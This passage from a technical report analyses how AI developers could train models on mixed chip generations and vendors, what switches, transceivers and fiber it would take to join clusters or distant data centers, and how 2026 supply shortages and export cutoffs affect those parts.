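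In HeterMoE's best-known result, two A40s and two V100s reached 95 percent of the speed of four A40s on average. However, a V100 is nearly as fast as an A40 on experts, so this was a much easier mix than one with a 2.5-fold gap. HeterMoE also averaged 1.18 times the combined speed of two separate clusters, one for each chip type, because it gave each type the work that suited it. The largest of these tests used 12 GPUs and models of up to 4.3 billion parameters.

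Zorse trained models up to three times as fast as earlier systems on the same mixed clusters. On the cluster of four H100s and 16 A100s, it trained a 65-billion-parameter model 2.6 times as fast as HexiScale, which ran short of memory. Guo and colleagues also trained on each chip type separately and found that its utilization was similar to that in the mixed cluster, but utilization in the mixed clusters varied widely. With 128 older GPUs in two cloud regions, it fell from 39 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model to 15 percent on one with 33 billion.

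TANGRAM's design most closely matches the way large companies own chips. These companies buy in bulk, so their fleets consist of a few large blocks of identical hardware. TANGRAM finds these blocks, divides the work within each one using existing planning software for uniform clusters, and connects the blocks in a pipeline. It trained models up to 2.3 times as fast as Metis and Sailor, two earlier systems for mixed clusters.

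The mixed-hardware systems used for comparison were weak baselines in some respects. According to Tao and colleagues, Aceso, a planner that ignores differences between chips, can produce plans that run up to twice as fast as Metis's, even on mixed clusters. Unlike Metis, Aceso can save memory by recomputing intermediate results. A large gain over another mixed-hardware system may therefore mean only that the other system lacked a standard technique.

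In one of TANGRAM's tests, four A100s took 32 seconds per training step. Adding eight older V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each cut this to 20 seconds, a 1.6-fold speedup, compared with the 1.8-fold speedup that the chips' peak speeds would have allowed. Adding four more V100s, with 16 gigabytes each, did not help because the links to them were too slow. TANGRAM can leave such chips out, and in another test its best plan used only the faster of two chip types.

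| System | Largest measured test | Largest model (parameters) | Against other systems on the same mixed chips | Against uniform clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexiScale, Yan and colleagues | 56 GPUs | 30 billion | 1.5 to 2.4 times as fast | 0.83 times as fast on average, at similar peak speed |
| Zorse, Guo and colleagues | 128 GPUs | 65 billion | Up to 3 times as fast | Similar utilization for each chip type |
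| TANGRAM, Tao and colleagues | 16 GPUs | 47 billion | Up to 2.3 times as fast | No test at equal peak speed |
| HeterMoE, Wu and colleagues | 12 GPUs | 4.3 billion | Up to 2.3 times as fast | 95% of the speed with half the A40s replaced by V100s |

### Mixing chips from different vendors

All Nvidia GPUs can exchange data through the same communication library, NCCL. AMD's counterpart, RCCL, has a similar interface, but connecting the two takes considerable engineering. The simple workaround is to copy all data through the servers' main processors, which is slow. The H2 team wrote a library that lets network cards read each chip's memory directly, which cut the average transfer delay to about a tenth. In a run on 1,408 chips, going back to copying through the main processors lengthened each step by only 10 percent, because the chips could compute during most transfers. Dividing the work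 equally among the chips had a larger effect, lengthening each step by 26 percent.

Chips from different vendors also produce slightly different results, because they add long lists of numbers in different orders and each addition involves rounding. Tang and colleagues trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each of their four chip types and compared its prediction error with the error on A100s. The average deviation ranged from 0.4 to 1.2 percent, within the team's limit of 1.5 percent. A hundred-day run with six-second steps has more than a million steps, so this test can't rule out problems that build up slowly. H2 limits the risk by keeping all copies of a given layer on one vendor's chips, so that chips combine gradients only with others of their own type and only intermediate results pass between vendors.

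Each vendor also has its own compiler and its own versions of the basic operations, some of which may be missing or less precise. The H2 team defined more than 300 standard operations and connected them to each vendor's software. A researcher can run an existing program on any of the chips by adding one line of code, but engineers have to repeat the underlying work for every new chip.

H2 is the largest test of mixed hardware, with up to 2,432 chips. Tang and colleagues compared the mixed cluster's speed with the combined speed of its chip types in separate training runs. When the batch grew along with the cluster, three types reached 109 percent of that combined speed and four types reached 104 percent. These figures exceed 100 percent because the separate runs were inefficient. One chip type ran short of memory on its own and had to repeat calculations. In a mixed pipeline, it could avoid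 this by taking a later stage, which needs less memory.

With a fixed batch, the same clusters reached only 90 and 77 percent. The team's measurements imply that adding 256 chips of the fourth type raised the total by less than 40 percent of what those chips achieved alone. That figure was almost 90 percent when the batch could grow. A frontier run already near its critical batch size would be closer to the fixed-batch case.

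Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, connected a server of eight Nvidia H200s to a server of eight AMD MI325Xs. They trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, splitting each into two pipeline stages with slightly more layers on the Nvidia side. The mixed system reached 98 percent of the Nvidia server's speed on one model and 94 percent on the other. These must be speeds per GPU, since the mixed system had twice as many GPUs as the Nvidia server.

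The AMD server alone was only 1 to 2 percent slower than the mixed system, so the two chips were nearly equal in speed, and the experiment reveals little about balancing fast and slow chips. It does show that combining vendors need not slow training much. The mixed system's speed was within 2 percent of the average of the two servers running separately, and its prediction error over 500 steps closely followed that of the single-vendor runs. However, training often froze during development, and the team had to debug extensively before it ran reliably.

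### Could TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs share a run?

None of these teams reports a run that combines GPUs with Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Guo and colleagues tested Zorse only on Nvidia hardware, though they write that engineers could adapt it to TPUs and AMD GPUs. H2 is the best evidence that such a run is possible, because its four types of chip came from vendors with separate software and very different designs.

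It would probably be most practical to keep each chip type in its own cluster, with its own compiler and network, and to exchange as little data as possible between clusters. Each cluster could run one stage of a pipeline, or it could train a full copy of the model and exchange gradients with the others through ordinary network equipment. Google has combined different TPU generations in one training run with Decoupled DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips synchronize only occasionally.

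Anthropic has an obvious use for this, because it runs Trainium chips at New Carlisle and Nvidia GPUs at the Colossus sites. To train one model on both, it would have to make chips from different vendors work together across distant sites.

### From small tests to frontier scale

Each of Zorse's three test clusters had about the same peak speed as eight H100s. H2's test used 2,432 chips, but all of them were slower than an A100, so their combined peak speed was less than that of 800 H100s. Colossus 2 has more than 1,800 times the peak speed of H2's test cluster.

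Dividing the work well among the chips should not be the main obstacle. H2's planner needed 12 seconds for 1,408 chips, and HexiScale's needed less than seven minutes for 1,024 GPUs. A frontier pool would also be simpler than many of the test clusters, with a few very large blocks of identical chips instead of a handful of chips of each type.

For chips from one vendor, a developer could put complete copies of the model on each block and vary only the batch size. If the newer chips are 2.5 times as fast, a group of them would process five sequences for every two processed by an equally large group of older chips. If the older chips have less memory, the developer could spread each copy over more of them. Only gradients would pass between generations, and the developer could tune each block as a uniform cluster.

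Reliability is harder to judge from small tests. Li and colleagues point out that Meta's training of Llama 3 suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, 148 of them from faulty GPUs. In a mixed cluster, losing a server can upset the balance between fast and slow groups, so the software would have to recalculate each group's share of the work and move parts of the model while the run continues. The published tests of mixed chips mostly measured speed over short runs, some only a few hundred steps long.

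Developers can also avoid mixing chip generations within a training step. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Different programs handle the two tasks, so older chips could generate the answers while newer ones update the model. The newer chips would then not have to wait for the older ones at every step.

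## Switches, network cards and optical transceivers for a larger cluster

With the usual layout and 64-port switches, joining two 50,000-chip clusters so that every chip can reach every other at full speed would take about 3,100 more switches and 200,000 more optical transceivers. A developer who rewires the existing network or accepts slower links between the two clusters needs far fewer new parts, and sometimes no new switches.

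### The path of a gradient

A network card reads a gradient straight from an accelerator's memory, cuts it into packets and addresses each one. Recent servers usually have one card per accelerator. The packets leave the card as electrical signals, which copper cables can carry only a few meters at current speeds. Longer links need an optical transceiver, a small module that plugs into the card or switch and converts the signals into light. Inside the module, a signal processor cleans up the electrical signal and a laser supplies the light.

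At the far end of the fiber, another transceiver converts the light back into an electrical signal for a switch. The switch chip reads each packet's address and sends the packet through a port that leads toward its destination. After one or more switches, the packet reaches another network card, which writes the data into its accelerator's memory. That accelerator adds its own gradient and passes the sum on. The final total returns to the first chip over the same kinds of links.

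*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks of OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest training clusters. On one of them, a two-byte message took 5.1 microseconds to arrive through one switch and 6.5 through three. Large transfers reached 96 percent of nominal speed in both cases. Extra switches within a site therefore cause little delay, although the network needs many more parts.

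### How many chips a network can reach

Most GPU clusters use a fat tree, a network with several tiers of switches. In a two-tier network of switches with k ports each, every bottom switch uses half its ports for chips and half for links to the top tier. Each top switch has one link to every bottom switch, so the network can have at most k bottom switches with k/2 chips each, or k²/2 chips in total.

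A three-tier network of k-port switches consists of pods joined by core switches. Each pod has k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle switches and serves k²/4 chips. Each core switch uses one port for each pod, so the network can have at most k pods and k³/4 chips. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) gives the number of core switches as (k/2)². Adding the k switches in each of the k pods brings the total to 5k²/4 switches.

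The switches that Araujo and colleagues used handle 51.2 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). With one network card per chip, they give these maximum sizes:

| Tiers | Chips | Switches | Switch ports per chip | Links per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2,048 | 96 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 65,536 | 5,120 | 5 | 3 |
| Four | 2,097,152 | 229,376 | 7 | 4 |

The number of ports per chip also gives a quick estimate for smaller networks. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) uses the same rule to estimate cost and power.

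A cluster of 50,000 chips needs 49 pods of 1,024 chips, so two such clusters have 98 pods. A core switch with 64 ports cannot connect to all of them. If engineers ran cables from the second cluster's pods to the first cluster's core switches, they would run out of ports after 15 pods.

### A parts list for two 50,000-chip clusters

If both clusters have three tiers of 64-port switches, full bandwidth and optical links throughout, they use five switch ports and three links per chip. Together they have about 7,800 switches, 600,000 transceivers (two per link) and 100,000 network cards.

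Adding a fourth tier raises the requirement to about 10,900 switches and 800,000 transceivers. The two clusters could supply all the network cards and the equipment already in the lower tiers. The developer would still need to obtain 3,100 switches, 200,000 transceivers and 100,000 fiber links. Half of the new switches would form the top tier. The other half would join the old core switches, which could now use only half their ports for pods because the rest would have to connect to the top tier.

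Newer switches avoid the extra tier. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Broadcom had by then been shipping a 100-terabit switch chip, Tomahawk 6, for more than a year. The chip supports 128 ports at 800 Gbps, enough to connect all 98 pods. The developer could replace only the core switches, using 1,024 new ones, and keep the existing transceivers wherever their range is long enough to reach the new location.

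Another way to reuse the old switches, described by Araujo and colleagues, is to split each 800 Gbps network card into eight 100 Gbps ports and connect each port to a separate network, called a plane. At 100 Gbps, the same switch chip has 512 ports, so two tiers can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 chips. The team calculated that this takes three fifths of the switches and two thirds of the optics of a three-tier network. Connecting 100,000 chips would take about 4,700 switches and 400,000 transceivers, well below what the two clusters already have.

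OpenAI has trained models on 75,000 GPUs with the networking software built for this design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes a two-tier Ethernet network for hundreds of thousands of GPUs at its Fairwater sites. But converting an existing cluster would require replacing or rerouting nearly every cable. The switches and transceivers would have to support split ports, and the network cards would have to spread each transfer over all the planes. The main new hardware would be cables and shuffle boxes, which are passive devices that regroup fibers. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) includes shuffle boxes in Nvidia's version of the design.

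The developer could also keep both three-tier networks and share them between the clusters. In each eight-accelerator server, four accelerators could connect to the first cluster's switches and four to the second's. Each network, or rail, would then serve 50,000 chips across both clusters, within the limit of 65,536. About 50,000 links would have to run between the clusters. Data changing rails would first cross the scale-up network inside a server. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), a design study for very large clusters, considers a more extreme version with a separate rail for each position in a rack. It notes that a failed GPU then causes trouble, because each GPU can reach only the GPUs in the same position in other racks.

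The cheapest option is to link the two clusters through spare ports. If each cluster has all 1,024 core switches, each switch has 15 free ports. Connecting every free port to one in the other cluster takes 15,360 cables and 30,720 transceivers, and provides 31 percent of full bandwidth between the clusters. Some clusters will have no free ports, because Nvidia's Spectrum-X design uses spare ports for parallel links when a network is below its maximum size.

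| Method | New switches | New transceivers | Bandwidth between clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth tier | 3,100 | 200,000 | Full |
| 128-port core switches | 1,024 | None if the old ones reach | Full |
| Two tiers with eight planes | None | None if the old ones can be split and reach | Full |
| Two shared rails | None | None if the old ones reach | Full within each rail |
| Spare core ports | None | 30,720 | 31 percent |

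### What slower links cost in training speed

Meta has trained frontier models on oversubscribed networks, in which chips can send more data than the upper tiers can carry. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster for Llama 4 that spans several buildings, with direct links between the buildings' top switches. Its oversubscription ratio is 1:2.8, both between large sections of one building and between buildings. In the network for Llama 3, the ratio between sections was 1:7.

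How much such a bottleneck slows training depends on what data crosses it. With data parallelism, each cluster can add up its own gradients first and exchange only the total, which is 4 terabytes each way for a model with 2 trillion parameters. A thousand 800 Gbps cables could carry that in 0.04 seconds, less than 1 percent of a six-second step, and the 15,360 cables in the table would need 3 milliseconds. A thousand cables are therefore enough for this kind of run, and a full fourth tier would add almost no speed.

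Traffic sent with every portion of text is more demanding. Suppose the transfers between two clusters take 0.5 seconds per step at full bandwidth, and the chips can hide up to 2 seconds of communication behind computation. At a bandwidth ratio of 1:2.8, the transfers take 1.4 seconds and remain hidden. At 1:7, they take 3.5 seconds, which lengthens a six-second step to 7.5 seconds and reduces training speed by a fifth. Distance also adds delay. Si and colleagues report that messages take 15 times as long between sections of one building as within a rack, and 30 times as long between buildings.

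Full bandwidth is mostly a convenience. Araujo and colleagues wanted it because it lets engineers place a job on any free chips. If the links between clusters have low bandwidth, each copy of the model has to stay inside one cluster, and a spare server can replace a failed one only in the same cluster. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* argues that full bandwidth is wasteful, because most traffic is local and the software that assigns jobs can keep it local.

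Older switches are poorly suited to large networks. A 25.6-terabit switch has only 32 ports at 800 Gbps, so a three-tier network of them can connect at most 8,192 chips, an eighth as many as with 64-port switches. Running each switch with 64 ports at 400 Gbps allows the larger network but halves each chip's bandwidth. These switches would be more useful for the lower-bandwidth links between clusters.

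Worn transceivers also do less harm between switches than on network cards. In a 50,000-GPU run at OpenAI, a faulty transceiver on a bottom switch reduced training speed by about 25 percent for a minute. Failures between the bottom and top switches had almost no effect, because the network cards sent data around them. If the transceiver on a network card fails, even briefly, the connections break and the run cannot continue through the failure. A developer with many old transceivers should therefore use them between switches, provided the network can route data around failed paths.

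### Which equipment works together

Clusters of A100s commonly have 200 Gbps network cards, H100 clusters have 400 Gbps, and recent Blackwell clusters have 800 Gbps. Engineers can often split an 800 Gbps switch port into two or four slower ones, as long as both ends run each of the link's parallel lanes at the same speed. Transfers between generations then run at the slower card's speed, which matters little if the two generations exchange only gradients.

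InfiniBand, the other common type of scale-out network, uses different switches from Ethernet. Many of Nvidia's network cards can run either protocol, so a developer could convert an InfiniBand cluster to Ethernet by replacing its switches and keeping its cards. In the two-cluster example, the Ethernet cluster would supply 3,900 of the 4,700 switches that the eight-plane design needs for all 100,000 chips.

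Two Ethernet clusters can still differ in how they send data. The usual protocol, RoCE, sends each transfer along a single path, which *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026) calls insufficient for large-scale training. MRC, the open protocol in OpenAI's clusters, spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths. Araujo and colleagues implemented it on Nvidia's ConnectX-8, AMD's Pollara and Vulcano, and Broadcom's Thor Ultra. The list doesn't include the ConnectX-7 cards common in H100 servers. If the two protocols share a network, single-path traffic can also congest one plane and slow MRC's transfers on all the others. It would be safer to leave older clusters on their own switches and connect them at the top layer of the network.

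Transceivers also have to match at both ends and reach the full length of the link. Common 800 Gbps types reach roughly 50 meters, 500 meters or 2 kilometers. Microsoft built its Fairwater data center with two stories partly to shorten the cables between racks. Joining two buildings could make many short-range transceivers useless, even if there were enough of them. Links between cities need different optical equipment.

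Google's TPUs use a torus rather than a fat tree for their fastest links. Each chip connects directly to six neighbors and passes on data meant for others. Optical circuit switches, which use mirrors to redirect beams of light, can combine blocks of TPUs into a larger torus. The mirrors move in milliseconds, but according to *An Information-Geometric Framework*, the whole change takes seconds because the transceivers and network cards have to restart.

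The routes through a torus get longer as it grows. In a three-dimensional torus of 4,096 chips, the most distant pair is 24 links apart, and doubling the number of chips raises that to about 30. In a three-tier fat tree, no two chips are more than six links apart. McClure, Wilson and colleagues calculated in *On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (2026) that large fat trees complete an all-reduce faster, but a torus is faster when every chip collects pieces of data from all the others.

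Amazon's Trainium chips also have their own scale-up links, called NeuronLink, and use Amazon's own network cards. None of these fast links can connect to Nvidia's NVLink, so data passing between TPUs, Trainium chips and GPUs would have to cross an ordinary data-center network.

### Where the parts come from

TSMC makes most of Broadcom's and Nvidia's switch and network-card chips. It also makes most of the signal processors for optical transceivers. Broadcom and Marvell are the leading designers of those processors.

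Lasers have a separate supply chain. Silicon cannot generate light efficiently, so manufacturers make lasers from indium phosphide. According to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*, the research firm TrendForce expected manufacturers to double their capacity for the two main types of data-center laser to 50.7 million a month in 2026. It expected Broadcom and Lumentum of the United States and Sumitomo Electric of Japan to account for 55 percent of the market.

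Earlier in the supply chain, China refined 69 percent of the world's new indium in 2025, according to US government figures cited in Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. Wallstreetcn's *磷化铟，再发预警* reports that much indium phosphide wafer production has ties to China, and that Taiwan dominates advanced epitaxy, the step that grows the laser's thin crystal layers on the wafer.

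Chinese companies also supply nearly two thirds of finished transceivers, according to an estimate in *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026), but they depend on foreign suppliers for some of the advanced components inside (Kwon, 2026, *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*). In August 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported in September that the commission's new equipment rules had spared them.

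### Shortages in 2026

Networking parts were scarce for much of 2026. In March, a Broadcom manager said that TSMC's limited capacity had "choked the supply chain" and that lasers and circuit boards were also short (Lee, 2026, *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*). The switch maker Arista warned of wafer shortages and lead times of more than 52 weeks (Fierce Network, *'AI tailwind' keeps Arista at No. 1 spot in data center switching*). By August, it was reporting "significant improvements" in supply (Cooney, 2026, *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*).

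Laser supply has been slower to recover. Lumentum's chief executive said in July that the company was shipping over 30 percent less than customers wanted. He has an interest in describing the shortage as severe, but the research firm LightCounting had also estimated in April that demand for transceivers was about 30 percent above supply. It expected the shortage to be over by the end of 2026.

That now looks optimistic. In *Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, Liu (2026) found that buyers in August were reserving indium phosphide far in advance, even though China had eased some export controls. Uko (2026) still described supply as tightly constrained on November 26 in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*.

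However, a single enlarged cluster needs only small quantities. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) forecast shipments of nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gbps or faster in 2026. The 200,000 needed for a fourth tier are slightly more than one day's shipments at that rate. A large company with existing contracts could redirect that many from other projects, while a smaller buyer might wait a year.

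### Which cutoffs would stop networking parts too

Networking parts would still be available if an export ban covered only accelerators, or if the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators ran short, since ordinary data-center switches and network cards don't use that memory. In both cases, shortages of networking parts would probably ease, because companies would no longer need to equip new clusters and could use the parts they had ordered for them to connect existing ones.

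A halt at TSMC would be much worse because it would stop production of most new switch chips, network-card chips and signal processors, as well as accelerators. If the cause affected all of Taiwan, it would also interrupt part of laser production. Factories in the United States and Japan could continue to make some lasers, but most transceivers would still lack a signal processor. Some short-range designs work without one.

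Broadcom and Nvidia would probably need more than a year to move their existing designs to Samsung or Intel, which also make advanced chips. Engineers would have to adapt each chip to a different manufacturing process, test it and start production. Long-term contracts would not help either. CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success* quotes Broadcom as saying it has secured component capacity for 2026 through 2028, but most of that is future production.

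A cutoff of Chinese indium phosphide and transceivers would leave switch chips available but make them hard to connect. Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, reported that China's export controls, in force since February 2025, had already delayed licenses and caused shortages. If a conflict cut off supplies of both Chinese optics and Taiwanese chips, developers would have to rely on warehouse stocks and parts from existing clusters.

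With those parts, the two clusters in the example could form an eight-plane network and still have about 3,100 switches and 200,000 transceivers left as spares. Even if they lacked the right network cards for that design, 1,000 cables with 2,000 transceivers would be enough for data parallelism. The developer could take these from a small cluster it was shutting down.

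## Synchronizing distant data centers over dedicated fiber

Two existing sites 1,100 kilometers apart could probably train a model with 5 trillion parameters synchronously and lose only about 5 percent of their speed to the network. The link would need about six pairs of optical fibers and 700 long-distance transceivers. Nvidia has shown that the method works over a similar distance with 3,072 GPUs. Google has trained frontier models across several data centers but has not said how far apart they were. No company appears to have documented a synchronous frontier run across sites hundreds of kilometers apart.

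### How sites combine their gradients

With data parallelism, each site trains its own copy of the model on a share of every batch proportional to its computing speed, so a site with 60 percent of the pool's speed takes 60 percent of the tokens. At the end of each step, the sites combine their gradient totals over the long-distance fiber.

Two sites can send each other their totals, but with 23 sites, each would have to send 22 copies. Arranging the sites in a ring avoids this. The software cuts the gradients into 23 pieces and assigns each to a different collecting site. Running totals for a piece travel toward its collecting site from both directions, and every site on the way adds its own numbers. The collecting site completes the sum and sends it back both ways. Each link carries slightly less than one full set of gradients in each direction, however many sites there are. The data travel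 halfway around the ring and back, which takes as long as one full circuit.

Shah and Blier (2026), in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, propose having the network do the copying and adding instead. Each site sends one stream. Network devices duplicate it where routes divide, and programmable chips near each destination add up the incoming streams. Some data centers already do this internally. The DoubleZero Foundation, where Shah and Blier work, has a long-distance network with the necessary equipment, but the paper's results come from simulations.

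### How long one synchronization takes

Two delays add up to the length of a synchronization:

synchronization time = route length × 5 microseconds per kilometer + gradient size ÷ bandwidth

The route length is the full circuit for a ring and the one-way distance for two sites that swap gradients. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters has 80 terabits of gradients. A 1,100-kilometer fiber route adds 5.5 milliseconds of delay. Sending the data takes 0.2 seconds at 400 terabits per second (Tbps), but more than two hours over a 10-gigabit office internet connection.

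Bandwidth explains why experts disagree about whether this kind of training is practical. Shah and Blier call plain synchronous training infeasible over wide-area networks, which they describe as having long, low-capacity links. They calculate that exchanging a trillion one-byte parameters every second would require about 10 Tbps. That rate is high for a shared network, but a single pair of dedicated fibers can carry five times as much.

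Fiber routes are longer than the straight line between two cities. In Nvidia's test between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers apart, a round trip took 21 milliseconds, twice what the formula gives for that distance. At the same ratio, the one-way delay between sites 1,100 kilometers apart would be about 11.5 milliseconds.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) contains the most detailed public plan for a large synchronous run. The plan places new data centers beside 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together, the sites would hold 51,000 racks, each with 72 Nvidia GPUs, and have a peak speed of 9 to 10 million H100e, about a quarter of all the AI compute running in November 2026.

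Epoch AI imagined a hundred-day training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion would take about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each update.

The gradients come to 1.15 petabits. With links of 6 petabits per second, sending them takes about 190 milliseconds. One trip around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, for a total of about 220. Even if the chips did no computing in that time, the run would take less than 5 percent longer.

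By the plan's estimate, the network would cost $410 million. Burying the fiber would cost about $290 million, including materials, and the switches another $120 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks about $150 billion.

Epoch AI's network budget is probably too low. It leaves out amplifiers, which boost the light along the way, and which Epoch AI estimated would add less than $5 million. That seems to be the cost for one fiber pair, and the design needs about 120. The budget also omits the transceivers that send light over long distances. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, each link needs 7,500 channels, so the 23 links need 345,000 transceivers, one at each end of every channel. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, these would cost about $3.5 billion. The whole network would then cost around ten times Epoch AI's estimate, but still less than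 2 percent of the price of the data centers and racks.

### Batch size and overlap

The design depends heavily on its batch size. Epoch AI extrapolated the 1.1 billion tokens from research by Bergsma and colleagues, who found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. The largest batch used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of 2024, had 63 million tokens. If 63 million were also the limit for the 10-gigawatt run, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds of computing, and a 220-millisecond synchronization would make the run about 80 percent longer.

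By the same square-root rule, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens could use batches of about 250 million tokens. Both figures are far larger than DeepSeek's, and the rule may not hold at that scale.

Epoch AI more cautiously assumed that all computing stops during a synchronization, although chips can send some gradients while they compute others. This overlap saves limited time because the gradients are final only during the last backward pass of a step. If a six-second step processes eight portions of text one after another, the last backward pass takes about half a second, which is long enough to hide most of a 0.3-second synchronization but not a two-second one.

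### Two existing sites

The sites in Epoch AI's design differ in size, but all would have the same new hardware and a network designed for the run. A developer who pools existing chips has to take the sites as they are, often with different chip generations. If one site is 5 percent slower than planned, it delays the run as much as the network would in Epoch AI's design, unless the software reduces that site's share of the batch.

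The table applies Epoch AI's method to two sites with a one-way delay of 11.5 milliseconds between them. It keeps Epoch AI's assumptions of 30 percent utilization, 18 total parameters for every active one, and synchronization that adds at most 5 percent to each step. The batch sizes follow the square-root rule.

| Model (parameters) | Chips at both sites (H100e) | Batch (tokens) | Computing per step | Bandwidth needed | Fiber pairs |
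|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 120,000 | 250 million | 5.9 seconds | 285 Tbps | 6 |
| 5 trillion | 1 million | 250 million | 0.7 seconds | 3,400 Tbps | 66 |
| 24 trillion | 1 million | 630 million | 8.5 seconds | 920 Tbps | 18 |

The required bandwidth rises when the number of chips grows faster than the batch. A larger model alone does not require a faster link, because with the same chips and the same batch, doubling the model's size doubles both the gradient data and the time each step takes. In the last row, the developer has about eight times as many chips as in the first and a batch 2.5 times as large, so the link has to be about three times as fast.

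The middle row is the worst case, but a developer would have little reason to attempt it. With a million H100e, training the smaller model on 100 trillion tokens would take about three days, so one site could do it alone in about a week. Linking the sites makes sense for the larger model in the last row, which would take both sites about a hundred days to train.

### Fiber and terminal equipment

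Epoch AI assumes that one fiber pair carries 64 channels of 800 Gbps each, or 51 Tbps in total. Each channel uses a different color of light and needs a transceiver at each end. The 120,000-H100e run would need about 360 channels and 700 transceivers, and the million-H100e run on the larger model would need about 1,150 channels and 2,300 transceivers. Channels may have to run more slowly on old fiber or very long routes, which would raise these numbers.

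The few public figures for installed links suggest that large companies are already close to this range:

- Microsoft's executive vice president Scott Guthrie said in 2025 that the company's wide-area network for AI supports up to 400 Tbps, according to *Multicluster training*. He did not say whether one route could carry all of it.
- The cloud company WhiteFiber has linked data centers at 136 Tbps over 83 kilometers of previously unused fiber, according to WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). WEKA supplies storage for the system.

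At 400 Tbps and with no overlap, synchronization would lengthen each step by 4 percent in the smaller run and 11 percent in the million-H100e run on the larger model. At 136 Tbps, the increases would be 10 and 33 percent.

Microsoft should have enough fiber. It installed more than 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in one year. Fiber miles normally count each strand separately, so six pairs over 700 miles would use 8,400, or 7 percent of what Microsoft installed that year, and perhaps twice as much if the route is indirect. A company with no fiber on the route would have to lease some or bury a new cable. At Epoch AI's price per kilometer, a 1,100-kilometer cable would cost about $60 million, but Epoch AI warns that getting permits to build across state lines would be complicated. A standard cable holds 144 pairs, far more than either run needs.

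The network cards inside the sites are fast enough. Each rack in Epoch AI's design can send 28.8 Tbps, so ten racks could fill the link for the smaller run. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) reports that Google's newest network carries up to 47 Pbps among 134,000 TPUs in one data center, more than 150 times the bandwidth of that link.

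If a cutoff also stopped production of the signal processors in transceivers, a developer would have to take long-distance transceivers from other routes. A large cloud company could probably find 700 by giving up some of its capacity for ordinary traffic. It could not find the 345,000 needed for Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network.

### Failures on long links

Random transmission errors should cause little trouble on a link with a very low error rate. Assuming such a link, Epoch AI calculated that about one packet per synchronization would arrive damaged, and that resending it would take around a millisecond. But *GeoPipe* reports that networks between data centers lose more packets than networks inside them and recover less well from failures.

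Congestion and broken links can cause longer delays. According to *ScaleAcross* (Inam, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2026), standard routing software can take several seconds, as long as a whole training step, to detect a failed link and find another path. It may also send several large transfers down the same path while other paths are empty. Two transfers that share a channel take twice as long, and every chip in the run waits for them. Inam and colleagues propose faster failure detection and a better way to spread transfers over the available paths, but they worked with a software emulation of two data centers.

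Ordinary long-distance switches also make arrival times unpredictable, because they store bursts of traffic in large buffers to prevent losses. Nvidia sells equipment that instead adjusts the sending rate to the distance. In the company's own test, an all-reduce ran nearly twice as fast as over standard Ethernet, though the sites were only 10 kilometers apart.

Reliability is much harder to maintain across many sites. If each of 23 sites were unavailable 1 percent of the time, and outages were independent, at least one site would be down 21 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for two sites. A run across many sites therefore has to continue when one drops out. Data parallelism makes this possible because the remaining sites can take over the missing site's share of the batch.

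Google has software that keeps a training run going when a group of chips fails. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that family of models, describes hardware failures several times an hour. After a failure, training continued on the remaining groups at about 97 percent of full speed. The changeover took tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the whole run had to wait for replacement machines. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing. About half of the lost time went to these changeovers and the rest to rare cases in which the changeover failed.

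### What companies have done

Nvidia ran the clearest long-distance test, training its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half in Ashburn. The run reached more than 96 percent of the speed of the same number of GPUs at one site, and utilization fell from 51 to 49 percent.

Nvidia's software first added up the gradients within each site, leaving each GPU with the site's total for one slice of them. Each GPU exchanged only its slice with the other site and then shared the result locally. The software also split these exchanges into small chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing.

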